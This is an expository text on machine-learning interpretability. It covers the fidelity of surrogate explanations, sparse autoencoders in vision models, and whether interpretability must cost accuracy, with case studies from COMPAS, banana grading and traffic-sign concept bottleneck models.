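In the stop sign example, suppose a small tree agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 test pictures, a fidelity of 95%. On the other 50, the tree explains a decision that the network didn't make. The network mislabels only ten pictures, so the tree misdescribes the network's decision five times as often as the network makes an error.

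The tree's accuracy must be between 94% and 96%. With only two classes, exactly one of the tree and the network is right whenever they disagree. If all 50 disagreements are on pictures the network labelled correctly, the tree gets 990 − 50 = 940 right. If they include all ten of the network's errors, the tree gets 990 − 40 + 10 = 960 right. Anyone who accepts that accuracy could use the tree as the classifier and have an exact account of every decision.

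Even high fidelity doesn't show that an explanation captures how the network works. A person who labelled every test picture correctly would agree with the network on 990 of them, a fidelity of 99%, while knowing nothing about how it worked. That person would also reproduce none of its ten errors, which are the decisions an engineer most wants to understand. The rule model wasn't designed to imitate the network, yet it agrees with it on between 940 and 948 pictures, depending on how many errors they share. Any two programs that are usually right will usually agree, even if they work differently. A better test would measure agreement on the network's errors and on unfamiliar pictures.

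Rudin also argues that a stand-in can make the same predictions as the original model using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. She would prefer people to call such stand-ins summaries of predictions.

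The same mistake could make a bad classifier look good. Suppose the network identifies stop signs by the sky behind them, but the engineer gives the tree only colour and shape as inputs. In the test pictures, the red octagons are also the objects with sky behind them, so the tree could match the network's outputs closely and make it appear that the network identifies stop signs by their colour and shape.

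The mismatch in answers is the easier of these two problems to manage. The engineer can run both programs on any picture and see whether they agree, and so can identify the 50 pictures without a valid explanation. But the comparison doesn't show whether the reasons are right for the other 950. Rudin's objection is therefore most serious when someone has to justify an individual decision, for example to a court, and less serious when the explanation only has to suggest an experiment. Singla and Feizi's highlighted regions were approximate but good enough to suggest where to add the noise.

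### Splitting the network's activity into features

Heat maps and stand-in models relate a network's answers to its inputs. Sparse autoencoders can help examine what happens in between. At each layer, many vision networks compute a list of numbers for every patch of the picture. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it may respond to several unrelated things. A popular hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units.

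A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the original list, x, into a much longer list, f, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from f:

f = max(0, A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Bf + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

A and B are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises the entries of f, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then collect the picture patches that produce the highest values of one entry of f, look for something the patches have in common, and name the feature after it.

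Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the caption-matching model CLIP, using lists of 24,576 features, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. In one demonstration, CLIP labelled a photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing and found a feature whose strongest examples were all blue feathers. They lowered that feature's value, rebuilt the network's internal numbers, and added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that the rest of the information stayed the same. CLIP then changed its label to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

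This is better evidence than a heat map. Changing one feature tests a specific guess about the cause, whereas highlighting the wing would not have shown whether its shape or the colour of its feathers mattered. The researchers ran a similar test on DINOv2, a vision model trained on pictures without captions. When they suppressed a "sand" feature throughout a beach scene, a program that had labelled some areas as sand relabelled them "earth" or "water", and its labels elsewhere hardly changed.

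However, Stevens and colleagues present mostly individual examples and do not measure how often such an intervention has the expected effect. They also had to search for suitable features by hand. A feature's name can also mislead. In their study, one DINOv2 feature responded to the Brazilian scenes they had chosen, and someone who stopped there might have called it "Brazil", but its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps.

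In a small study, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested the effect of such features more systematically. He trained a network to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and chose eight features that appeared to represent parts such as landing gear and cabin windows. For each feature, he blurred the area around the 50 patches that activated it most strongly. This changed the network's classification in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% when he blurred a random area of the same size. The random areas may have contained more sky and less aircraft, which would account for part of the difference. The rate varied by feature, from 54% for one associated with the housings under an airliner's wings to 4% for one associated with the landing gear of the Boeing 737.

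When Sharma left the picture alone and set one of the eight features to zero inside the network, the answer never changed, even when he did this across the whole picture. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over many features and locations, so losing one makes little difference. The features also didn't always match a single part, as the one for landing gear sometimes responded to engines. The study covers one network and eight hand-picked features out of 8,192, so we can't tell how typical the result is. But it does show that a feature can point to an important part of a picture even though the network's answer doesn't depend on that feature. The blue jay may have been an easy case, since it differed from its nearest competitor mainly in one colour.

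Researchers have also begun to check whether the names given to features fit. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compare features with labels people have given to pictures, such as "striped belly" for a bird. A match could be a coincidence, because a feature that responds to some background will appear to detect stripes if striped birds tend to live there. They therefore made pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one respect, such as whether the bird's belly is plain or striped. A feature that represents stripes should be active only for the picture with stripes.

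They also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones with random weights. A measure of interpretability should easily distinguish the two, but of the measures they evaluated, only their own did so reliably. A study that relies on just one of the other measures may therefore provide little evidence that its features are interpretable.

Longer lists of features made it easier to find a match for each human label but often made the features respond less correctly to the paired pictures. This may be because longer lists allow more coincidental matches, or because an autoencoder can split one concept into several narrower features. Klotz and colleagues recommend lists of moderate length. Their method can only recognise concepts that someone has annotated, so it would not credit a feature that accurately detected traces of file compression, although a network may well use such traces.

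Another way to check a description of a feature is to test how well it predicts the feature's behaviour. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that divides pictures into patches and writes a caption for each. A language model reads the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's value on every patch, and proposes a description of what the patches have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's values on ten other pictures, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

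The researchers validated this score in a study with human users. They found that the established measures of interpretability correlated neither with it nor with one another. The score is biased towards features that a caption can express, so it may underrate a subtle texture that might be meaningful to a person but is hard to put into words. Because the measures disagree, a buyer who is told that a network's features are interpretable should ask what was measured.

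Fidelity matters here too. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) replaces the activity of one layer in a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then runs the rest of the model from there. Researchers can compare the modified model's outputs with the original's. Close agreement would show that the features preserve the information the model needs, but not that a person can follow the model, because everything after the replaced layer is as opaque as before.

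An engineer could already use these methods to study the errors of the network that sorts stop signs. They could look for features that are active on the eight missed signs, find one that seems to represent folds in fabric, and suppress it to see whether the answers change. If they did, that would be good evidence that the feature contributed to those errors. Showing that the network does not use something, such as the sky, is harder. Suppressing a "sky" feature might change nothing because the network has spread the same information over other features, or because the autoencoder never captured it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that no general theorem yet guarantees that the recovered features are all the features a model uses. A reader can settle the question for the rule model in a minute, because only red regions affect its answer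 and a blue sky contains none.

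## Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

The usual argument for a trade-off is short. Interpretable classifiers are a subset of all classifiers, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set. If H is the set of all classifiers under consideration, H_I the interpretable ones among them, and R(h) the share of all possible pictures that a classifier h gets wrong, then

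min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the best classifier overall is more accurate than the best interpretable one, since they may be the same classifier.

The argument would still hold if the rule model beat the network, since both belong to H and neither has to be the best of its kind. It also leaves open whether a readable program could give the same answers as the best network. The same classifier can be written in several forms, and if somebody found a short rule list that agreed with the best network on every picture, requiring interpretability would not reduce accuracy.

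A more practical limitation is that programmers use the classifier that training finds from a limited number of labelled pictures, not the best classifier in H.

### What a program could learn and what it does learn

Let ĥ be the classifier that training returns, and R*(H) the lowest error rate that any classifier in H achieves. Then

R(ĥ) = R*(H) + [R(ĥ) − R*(H)]

The first term is the approximation error, which remains no matter how many pictures the programmer collects. The second is the estimation error, the extra mistakes made because the training pictures were too few or too unrepresentative to identify the best classifier. The subset argument applies only to the approximation error.

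The figures below are invented. With ample training data they reproduce the error rates of the two programs in the running example.

| Training pictures | Program | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Network | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ample | Rule model | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 200 | Network | 0.5% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 200 | Rule model | 4.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

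With 200 pictures, the rule model is 3.5 points more accurate than the network, although the best possible network is still four points more accurate than the best possible set of rules. Many settings of the network's weights would fit 200 pictures perfectly, and some of them would rely on the sky or the lighting in one photographer's studio. The rule model has only a few numbers to set, so a small collection is enough to set them fairly well.

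Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy study this effect in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They don't define interpretability. They assume only that people can sort classifiers into interpretable and not interpretable, that they do so without looking at the training data, and that the learning algorithm picks whichever permitted classifier makes the fewest mistakes on that data. For such an algorithm, they show that

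estimation error ≤ 2 × max |R(h) − R̂(h)| over H

where R̂(h) is the error rate of h on the training pictures. The right-hand side depends on the classifier whose training score is most misleading. Removing classifiers from H can't make that worst case any worse, so a demand for interpretability either lowers the ceiling on the estimation error or leaves it where it was.

The ceiling also falls as the number of training pictures, m, grows, roughly in proportion to √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures how flexible H is, and equals the largest number of pictures for which H contains a classifier for every possible labelling. If the programmer has already defined "red", and training sets only how much a region's width and height may differ, the VC dimension is 1, because no setting makes the program call the squarer of two red regions a jacket and the other a stop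 sign. A network with millions of weights can typically reproduce any labelling of 200 pictures, even a random one, so a perfect score on them would be little evidence that it can classify new pictures.

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible. When training pictures are plentiful relative to the flexibility of H, the estimation errors are small, and whichever set has the lower approximation error yields the more accurate classifier. When pictures are scarce, restricting the choice to interpretable classifiers may reduce accuracy, leave it unchanged, or improve it.

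If both estimation errors in the example fell in proportion to 1/√m from their values at 200 pictures, the network would overtake the rule model at about 700 pictures. When the best classifier in a set makes almost no mistakes, the ceiling on estimation error can fall faster, in proportion to 1/m. If the network's error fell at that rate and the rule model's at the slower one, the network would be ahead from about 350 pictures.

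These calculations treat ceilings as if they were actual errors, but a trained network's error is often far below its ceiling. Engineers with only 200 pictures also usually adjust a network already trained on a much larger collection rather than train one from scratch. This should keep the estimation error well below the invented 9%. The reversal is therefore possible, but probably uncommon for ordinary photographs.

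Finding a readable classifier can also take more computing than finding an unreadable one. Suppose each picture comes with a list of yes-or-no features, and we want a rule with three alternatives, such as "red and octagonal, or red and lettered, or octagonal and white-bordered". Computer scientists have proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no fast algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. But any such rule can also be written as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each with three parts joined by "or", and a fast algorithm can learn that version. With 20 features and their opposites, there are 40³, or 64,000, combinations to consider. The resulting list may be just as accurate, but it would be too long for most people to want to read.

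### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and debt. On such data, she writes, neural networks and other complex models often perform no better than a short rule list or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

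One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting re-arrest that takes more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the three rules have similar false positive rates and similar false negative rates on the Florida data.

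CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the programmer would give up to have one fewer rule. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 training pictures, the rule model would gain a rule about corners only if that rule corrected at least ten mistakes. CORELS can rule out most of the enormous number of possible lists without checking each one, and it found the best list for the Florida records in under a minute.

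The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't test a complicated learned model against a simple one. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison does suggest that keeping COMPAS secret and using 130 inputs did not make it more accurate. Rudin cites other research that tested complicated learned models against simple ones and found that standard and interpretable methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

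The 130 inputs may even reduce accuracy in practice. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each answer, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A test on correctly entered records would not reveal this problem.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well as opaque ones on the competition's data. A team that included her won a prize with an additive model, which scores each input separately and adds up the scores. She describes performance as equal in both the FICO and COMPAS cases but gives no accuracy percentages, so her paper doesn't show how close the results were.

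Credit scoring provided similar evidence more than 20 years ago. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recounts an exchange between Breiman, a statistician who argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception.

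Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because he judged simple models by poor examples. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He had in mind trees built by CART, an algorithm he had helped create in 1984, which uses rules of thumb and doesn't check whether a different tree would do better overall. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes. If Rudin is right, some of the loss in accuracy that people blamed on interpretability was due to poor search.

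Interpretability can also improve accuracy by helping people correct the data. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression models and made comments that helped her team find faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of gain, because it keeps the data and the set of interpretable classifiers fixed while the algorithm learns.

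All these examples are successes from people who were looking for good interpretable models, so they can't show how often such attempts fail. Rudin also contributed to several of them. None of this makes the results wrong, and her complaint that researchers seldom make a serious attempt at such models is reasonable.

### Many good models

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that interpretable models can be accurate in many fields. Several very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin argues that if there are many accurate models, at least one is likely to be interpretable.

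Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the argument precise. For a set of models F, they define the Rashomon set as

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

where L is the loss on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the extra loss that someone is willing to accept. If L is the error rate, the best model is right on 99% of the training pictures and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model that is right on at least 98%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to this set.

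Suppose F contains 100,000 models, and 1% of them are good enough to be in the Rashomon set. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and they are spread through F as if picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is good is about 99.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the chance falls to about 41%, and F would need more than 5,000 simple models to make it nearly certain that one is good.

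Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that real interpretable models aren't a random sample. Rule lists, for example, resemble one another, so all of them might be bad at the same task. The researchers therefore prove another theorem with more realistic conditions. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, and that the losses of any two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. The simple model's loss can then exceed the complex model's by at most Kδ.

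The first of those conditions, that some simple model closely imitates the best network, already contains most of the conclusion. If it holds, a simple model is nearly as accurate as the network, whether the Rashomon set is large or small. The size of the set affects how many such models there are. In image recognition, people disagree about whether a simple model can come that close. The researchers say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

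If several different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well on a data set, its Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, suggests checking this with boosted decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. This takes much less effort than searching for the best possible rule list, although similar scores are only a hint that a good one exists.

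### The role of noise

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that so many models are equally good largely because the inputs can't fully predict the labels. Whether someone is arrested within two years, for example, depends partly on events that court records don't contain, such as whether they find a job. Clerical mistakes add to the uncertainty, and the paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are noisy.

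The effect is easy to calculate if the noise is purely random. Let a classifier have an error rate of e, and suppose someone flips each label with probability ρ. The classifier will then appear to be wrong when it was right and the label flipped, or when it was wrong and the label didn't flip:

e′ = (1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If ρ is 20%, the network's error rate rises from 1% to 20.6% and the rule model's from 5% to 23%, so the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. The outcome of each test case also becomes less predictable. Its variance, e′(1 − e′), rises from about 0.01 to 0.16 for the network.

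When variance is higher, a model that does well on the training data is more likely to have done so by luck and to do worse on new data. A competent analyst notices this and switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees. In experiments on 19 data sets, the simpler sets of models had higher Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of the models in them came close to the best. The analyst may then find an even simpler model that does just as well.

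By this reasoning, simple models are most likely to match complex ones where chance or missing information affects the outcome most. It also suggests why a simple stand-in for a network usually loses some accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) says that approximating an existing model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, whereas learning from noisy real labels doesn't. A network gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so a tree that has to reproduce those answers doesn't benefit from noise.

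### Objections to Rudin

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) agree with Rudin that people accept the trade-off too readily, but they think she goes too far in the other direction. They defend a modest version of the trade-off, that for some real tasks a gain in performance necessarily reduces explainability. Because one such task would prove this claim, Rudin's examples from other tasks can't refute it, however many there are. Nor would one such task refute Rudin's claim that there is often no trade-off on tables of meaningful features.

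Crook and colleagues argue mainly that some tasks depend on "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that nobody can state simply. Rudin suggests that if a pattern is important enough to help an opaque model, an interpretable model might also be able to find and use it. In reply, Crook and colleagues point to the history of image recognition and language processing. For decades, researchers designed features by hand or derived them with simple general-purpose algorithms, and the results were inadequate. Performance improved dramatically once networks learned their own features.

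Over several decades, many capable people had strong reasons to look for good hand-made features and did not find them. This is good evidence that such features are at least very hard to find, though it doesn't prove they are impossible. Part of the improvement in accuracy also came from faster computers and larger data sets, which would have helped some simpler methods too.

Crook and colleagues also point out that people may know which features matter without being able to write them down for a computer. For example, nobody has a short definition of a sleeve in terms of pixels. Even if engineers could define each feature separately, there might be too many to define by hand.

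They make three objections to the Rashomon argument:

- Rudin gives no rigorous reason to think that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models.
- A decision tree or rule list may stop being understandable if it has to grow very large to match a network's accuracy.
- Even if a good interpretable model exists, finding it may take an unreasonable amount of time, since finding the best decision tree is computationally hard in the worst case.

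The objection about rigour is now weaker for tables of data about people. The study of noise, published a few months after the criticism, gives a reason to expect large Rashomon sets there. The theorem about approximation gives conditions under which large sets contain simple models, though few people could check those conditions. The objection about size is sound, as the list of 5,000 rules showed. The objection about time is weaker for small tables, since CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute despite the worst-case difficulty. It is stronger for pictures, where someone has to design the features before searching for rules.

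Crook and colleagues therefore treat time as part of the trade-off. With more time, a team may improve accuracy, interpretability or both, but in a fixed time it may have to choose between them. They also argue that if one team gets a year to refine readable features, a fair comparison would give another team a year to study an opaque network with the best explanation methods, some of which they consider more faithful than Rudin does. The comparison they ask for is reasonable, though after that year the network's users might still have only an approximate account of its decisions.

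### Does Rudin's argument apply to pictures?

Rudin's theory gives little reason to expect a short rule list to match a neural network on raw pictures. In her 2025 paper, she distinguishes noisy problems from non-noisy ones and counts computer vision as non-noisy, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She writes that very complex networks dominate non-noisy problems, where the Rashomon effect may not occur to the same extent.

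Comparing algorithms supports the same conclusion. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* says in an appendix that the choice of algorithm does affect performance on images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels or sound. Image recognition does have many equally good models in another sense, but that doesn't help if none of them is close to a readable model. The two copies of ResNet18, for example, relied on different pixels, and nobody could follow either of them.

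Whether a problem is noisy also depends on the classifier's inputs. A full photograph leaves almost no doubt about whether it shows a stop sign or a jacket. But if the program reduces each photograph to the colour and proportions of its largest region, a stop sign and a spread-out red jacket may have identical measurements. The label is then no longer certain given the inputs.

Suppose that 45 of every 1,000 pictures show jackets with the same two measurements as stop signs. The best answer for those measurements is still "stop sign", because far more of the pictures that share them show signs. Any classifier that uses only the two measurements will therefore get at least 45 of every 1,000 pictures wrong. This 4.5% is the rule model's approximation error, and a neural network given the same two measurements could not avoid it.

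If φ(x) stands for the measurements that a program takes from a picture x, the general result is

lowest possible error using φ(x) ≥ lowest possible error using x

An engineer who compared rules and networks on a table of these measurements might therefore find no trade-off, as Rudin did with credit data. The program would already have lost accuracy when it replaced the photograph with two numbers. In credit scoring or criminal justice, the comparison usually starts with the table, because the lender or court has no equivalent of the full photograph.

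Designing better features, the kind of work Rudin recommends, can reduce the loss of accuracy. A reliable count of corners, for example, would separate most of the 45 jackets from the signs. Features would be much harder to define for dog breeds or for the many kinds of clothing in a shop's catalogue, and the criticism by Crook and colleagues is stronger in those cases.

For most image tasks, Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, rather than short rule lists. She thinks that sparsity, the use of only a few inputs, makes no sense as a standard of interpretability for pixels. To classify a bird, such a network might match its head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from, an experimental result that the Rashomon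 argument doesn't explain. They are less interpretable than the rule model. A user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted, but another part of the network, with weights that nobody can read, determines what counts as similar.

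## What interpretability has cost in image recognition

Researchers have built several kinds of interpretable image classifier and tested them against opaque networks on the same images. The interpretable model has been as much as 11 percentage points less accurate, and occasionally more accurate. Each result compares two particular models, so it only estimates the accuracy lost to interpretability, which is the gap between the best available model and the best available interpretable one. The estimate is too high if the interpretable model is poor and too low if the opaque network is weak.

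The models also differ in how much of their computation a person can follow. Some consist of a few thresholds on colour, while others are ordinary networks in which only the last step is readable. The accuracy gap tends to be smaller when a model keeps more of the network, so a model with a small gap may still be hard to understand.

### Measurements chosen by hand

Workers at the wholesale fruit market in Treviso, Italy, judge crates of bananas by their ripeness. Rizzo, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead*, tried to automate the job with a decision tree that uses only the average colour of the fruit. They had 927 photographs, which experts at the market had labelled with one of four grades. For each picture, the program takes four steps:

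1. It cuts away the crate and keeps the bananas.
2. It sets the brightness to a common level.
3. It averages the red, green and blue values, which leaves three numbers.
4. It compares those numbers with a series of thresholds until it reaches a grade.

The tree classified 97.16% of the pictures correctly. A vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate, reached 99.67%, or 2.51 points more. The tree scored only 0.27 points below MobileNetV2, a network light enough for cheap devices, and 3.67 points above a simple network trained from scratch. Someone who reported only the last comparison could claim that interpretability had improved accuracy. The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model is the gap between it and the strongest alternative, which here is the transformer.

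The tree made about 28 mistakes per 1,000 pictures, nearly nine times as many as the transformer's three. The mistakes were mild, since the programs confused only neighbouring grades. Three people from the trade also graded 300 of the pictures and matched the labels only 75% of the time on average. Either experts disagree about ripeness, or it is harder to judge from a photograph than from a real crate.

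Rizzo and colleagues enlarged the collection with rotated, blurred and partly erased copies of the pictures. If copies of the same picture of a crate ended up in both the training set and the test set, the networks' scores would have risen more than the tree's, because the tree receives only three numbers and can hardly memorise a crate from them. The true loss of accuracy could then be smaller than 2.51 points.

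Rizzo and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 20 people involved in grading bananas compared three explanations of the same grade. Two were heat maps of the transformer's decision, made with the popular methods LIME and SHAP, and the third was a colour chart showing where the tree had placed the bananas. Seven people found the colour chart most informative, and three found nothing useful. The other ten split almost evenly between the heat maps, even though the researchers thought the highlighted regions looked random.

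In the same questionnaire, 70% of respondents said they would give up about 5% of accuracy, twice what the tree lost, for a more transparent program. But people answering a questionnaire don't have to deal with the extra errors, and the pilot didn't test whether an explanation helped anyone grade bananas better. Larger user studies have tried to measure that.

Average colour works for bananas because ripeness is largely a matter of colour, but clothes need more than that. Tangseng and Okatani (2019), in *Toward Explainable Fashion Recommendation*, built a program that grades an outfit as good or bad from photographs of the separate items. Their ordinary version passes each colour photograph through a network already trained to recognise objects. The redesigned version first reduces each item to its three main colours and a drawing of its edges, which preserves the shape and texture, then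 passes the drawing through the same kind of network. The ordinary version graded 79.19% of the test outfits correctly and the redesigned one 76.36%, a loss of 2.83 percentage points.

A person can name the inputs of the redesigned version but can't follow what the model does with them, so most of it is still opaque. To explain a low grade, the program calculates how strongly each feature of each item affected the score, and may pick out the colour of the shoes. This is a post-hoc explanation like a heat map, but with named inputs. The redesign therefore gave up the 2.83 points for clearer explanations of a model that is still mostly opaque.

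Tangseng and Okatani later tried several arrangements of layers, and the best reached 80.75%. The 79.19% for the ordinary version dates from before that tuning, so it would be unfair to conclude that the redesign was more accurate. They also chose the best arrangement by its score on the test outfits, which probably inflates that score a little. The task was to judge whether clothes go together, so the result is weak evidence of how well a readable program could recognise a jacket.

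### A sequence of simple questions

*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that works like twenty questions. The user supplies a list of questions about the picture. The program picks one, uses the answer to update the probability of each class, and chooses the next question based on the answers so far. It stops when its prediction is confident enough, and the questions and answers serve as the explanation.

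To choose a question, the program uses a method called information pursuit:

next question = argmax I(q(X); Y | answers so far), over all questions q

Here q(X) is the answer to question q about the picture X, and Y is the class. The mutual information I measures how much, on average, the answer would reduce uncertainty about the class.

With 500 stop signs and 500 jackets, the initial uncertainty is one bit. Suppose all of the signs and 100 of the jackets are red. If the answer to "Is it red?" is no, the object must be a jacket. If the answer is yes, five in six of the remaining objects are signs, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Since six in ten pictures get a yes, the average uncertainty left is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the question removes 0.61 bits. "Is there sky behind it?" would remove only 0.28 bits if the answer was yes for 400 signs and 100 jackets. The program would therefore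 start with the question about red, and a user who didn't want it to rely on sky could remove that question from the list.

The researchers tested the method on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 questions about features such as belly colour and beak shape. For one picture, the first five answers showed that the bird had a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow on its throat or upper parts, which left four likely species. After nine questions, the program gave the correct species, the great crested flycatcher, a probability of 99%. On average, the program needed 14.7 questions per bird. It was right 76.73% of the time, compared with 82.70% for an opaque network.

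For clothing, they used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of garments, shoes and bags in ten classes. They converted every picture to pure black and white, and each question asked for the contents of one patch of three by three pixels. The program reached 85.60% accuracy, compared with 96.70% for the best opaque network they found in the literature. This loss of 11.1 points is the largest in any of their picture tests, and their other results show where most of it came from:

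- An opaque network that received the answers to every question reached 88.43%, which is 8.27 points below the best network.
- Replacing that network with the probability model behind information pursuit lowered accuracy by another 0.87 points, to 87.56%.
- Stopping after a few questions instead of asking them all cost the last 1.96 points.

About three quarters of the loss therefore occurred before the program asked any questions. The researchers say that some classes, such as shirts and pullovers, are harder to tell apart in black and white. The network they trained on the answers had only four layers, which may also explain part of the difference. On the birds, an opaque network given the answers to all the questions scored 76.30%, slightly less than information pursuit. Nearly all the loss there came from describing the bird by its listed features, as one would expect from the earlier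 argument about reducing a photograph to a few measurements.

A person can read the questions and answers about the bird, but the two networks behind them are opaque. One produces the answers, and the other supplies the probabilities that determine what to ask next. If the first network labels a brown belly yellow, the explanation will repeat the mistake without giving a reason for it.

### Concept bottlenecks for traffic signs

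A concept bottleneck model also describes a picture by named features, but it predicts all of them at once. One part, g, turns the picture x into a list of concepts, and another part, f, turns that list into a class:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Since f receives only ĉ, everything that affects the answer has to pass through the concepts. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses this design on German traffic signs. It is the closest real test of the stop-sign half of the running example.

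The pictures came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 kinds of sign, photographed in different light and sometimes damaged or partly hidden. The researchers described the signs with 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. Each kind of sign has a different combination of concepts. A roadworks sign, for example, is white and triangular with a red border and the symbol for a construction site.

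The researchers first trained a large network to predict the concepts. They then rounded each prediction to yes or no and trained a small network to identify the kind of sign from the rounded predictions. For comparison, they trained the same large network to predict the sign directly. Over 50 runs with different random starting points, the concept model averaged 97.34% accuracy and the direct model 99.06%, a loss of 1.72 points. On the 12,630 test pictures, the concept model averaged about 336 errors and the direct model about 119.

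The loss was larger when every kind of sign counted equally. Average recall, the share of each kind that the model recognised, fell from 98.63% to 95.72%. This suggests the concept model did worst on signs with few pictures, which a single accuracy figure tends to hide. The best of the 50 concept models reached 98.15%, compared with 99.55% for the best ordinary network.

To see where the errors arose, the researchers compared the predicted concepts with the predicted signs in one concept model:

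| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

All 285 times the model misclassified a sign, it had also made a mistake in recognising concepts. In the 57 pictures in the top right, it gave the correct answer for partly incorrect reasons. In one of them, it correctly recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit but reported a red border that the sign didn't have.

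From these numbers, one can also see that the second part of the model could be made fully readable with little loss of accuracy. The small network that turns concepts into signs has two hidden layers, so it is harder to follow than a rule. A table listing the concepts of each sign would have classified the same 12,288 pictures correctly. Even if it had failed on all of the other 57, accuracy would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. The large network that recognises the concepts would remain opaque.

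### What the concepts add to a safety case

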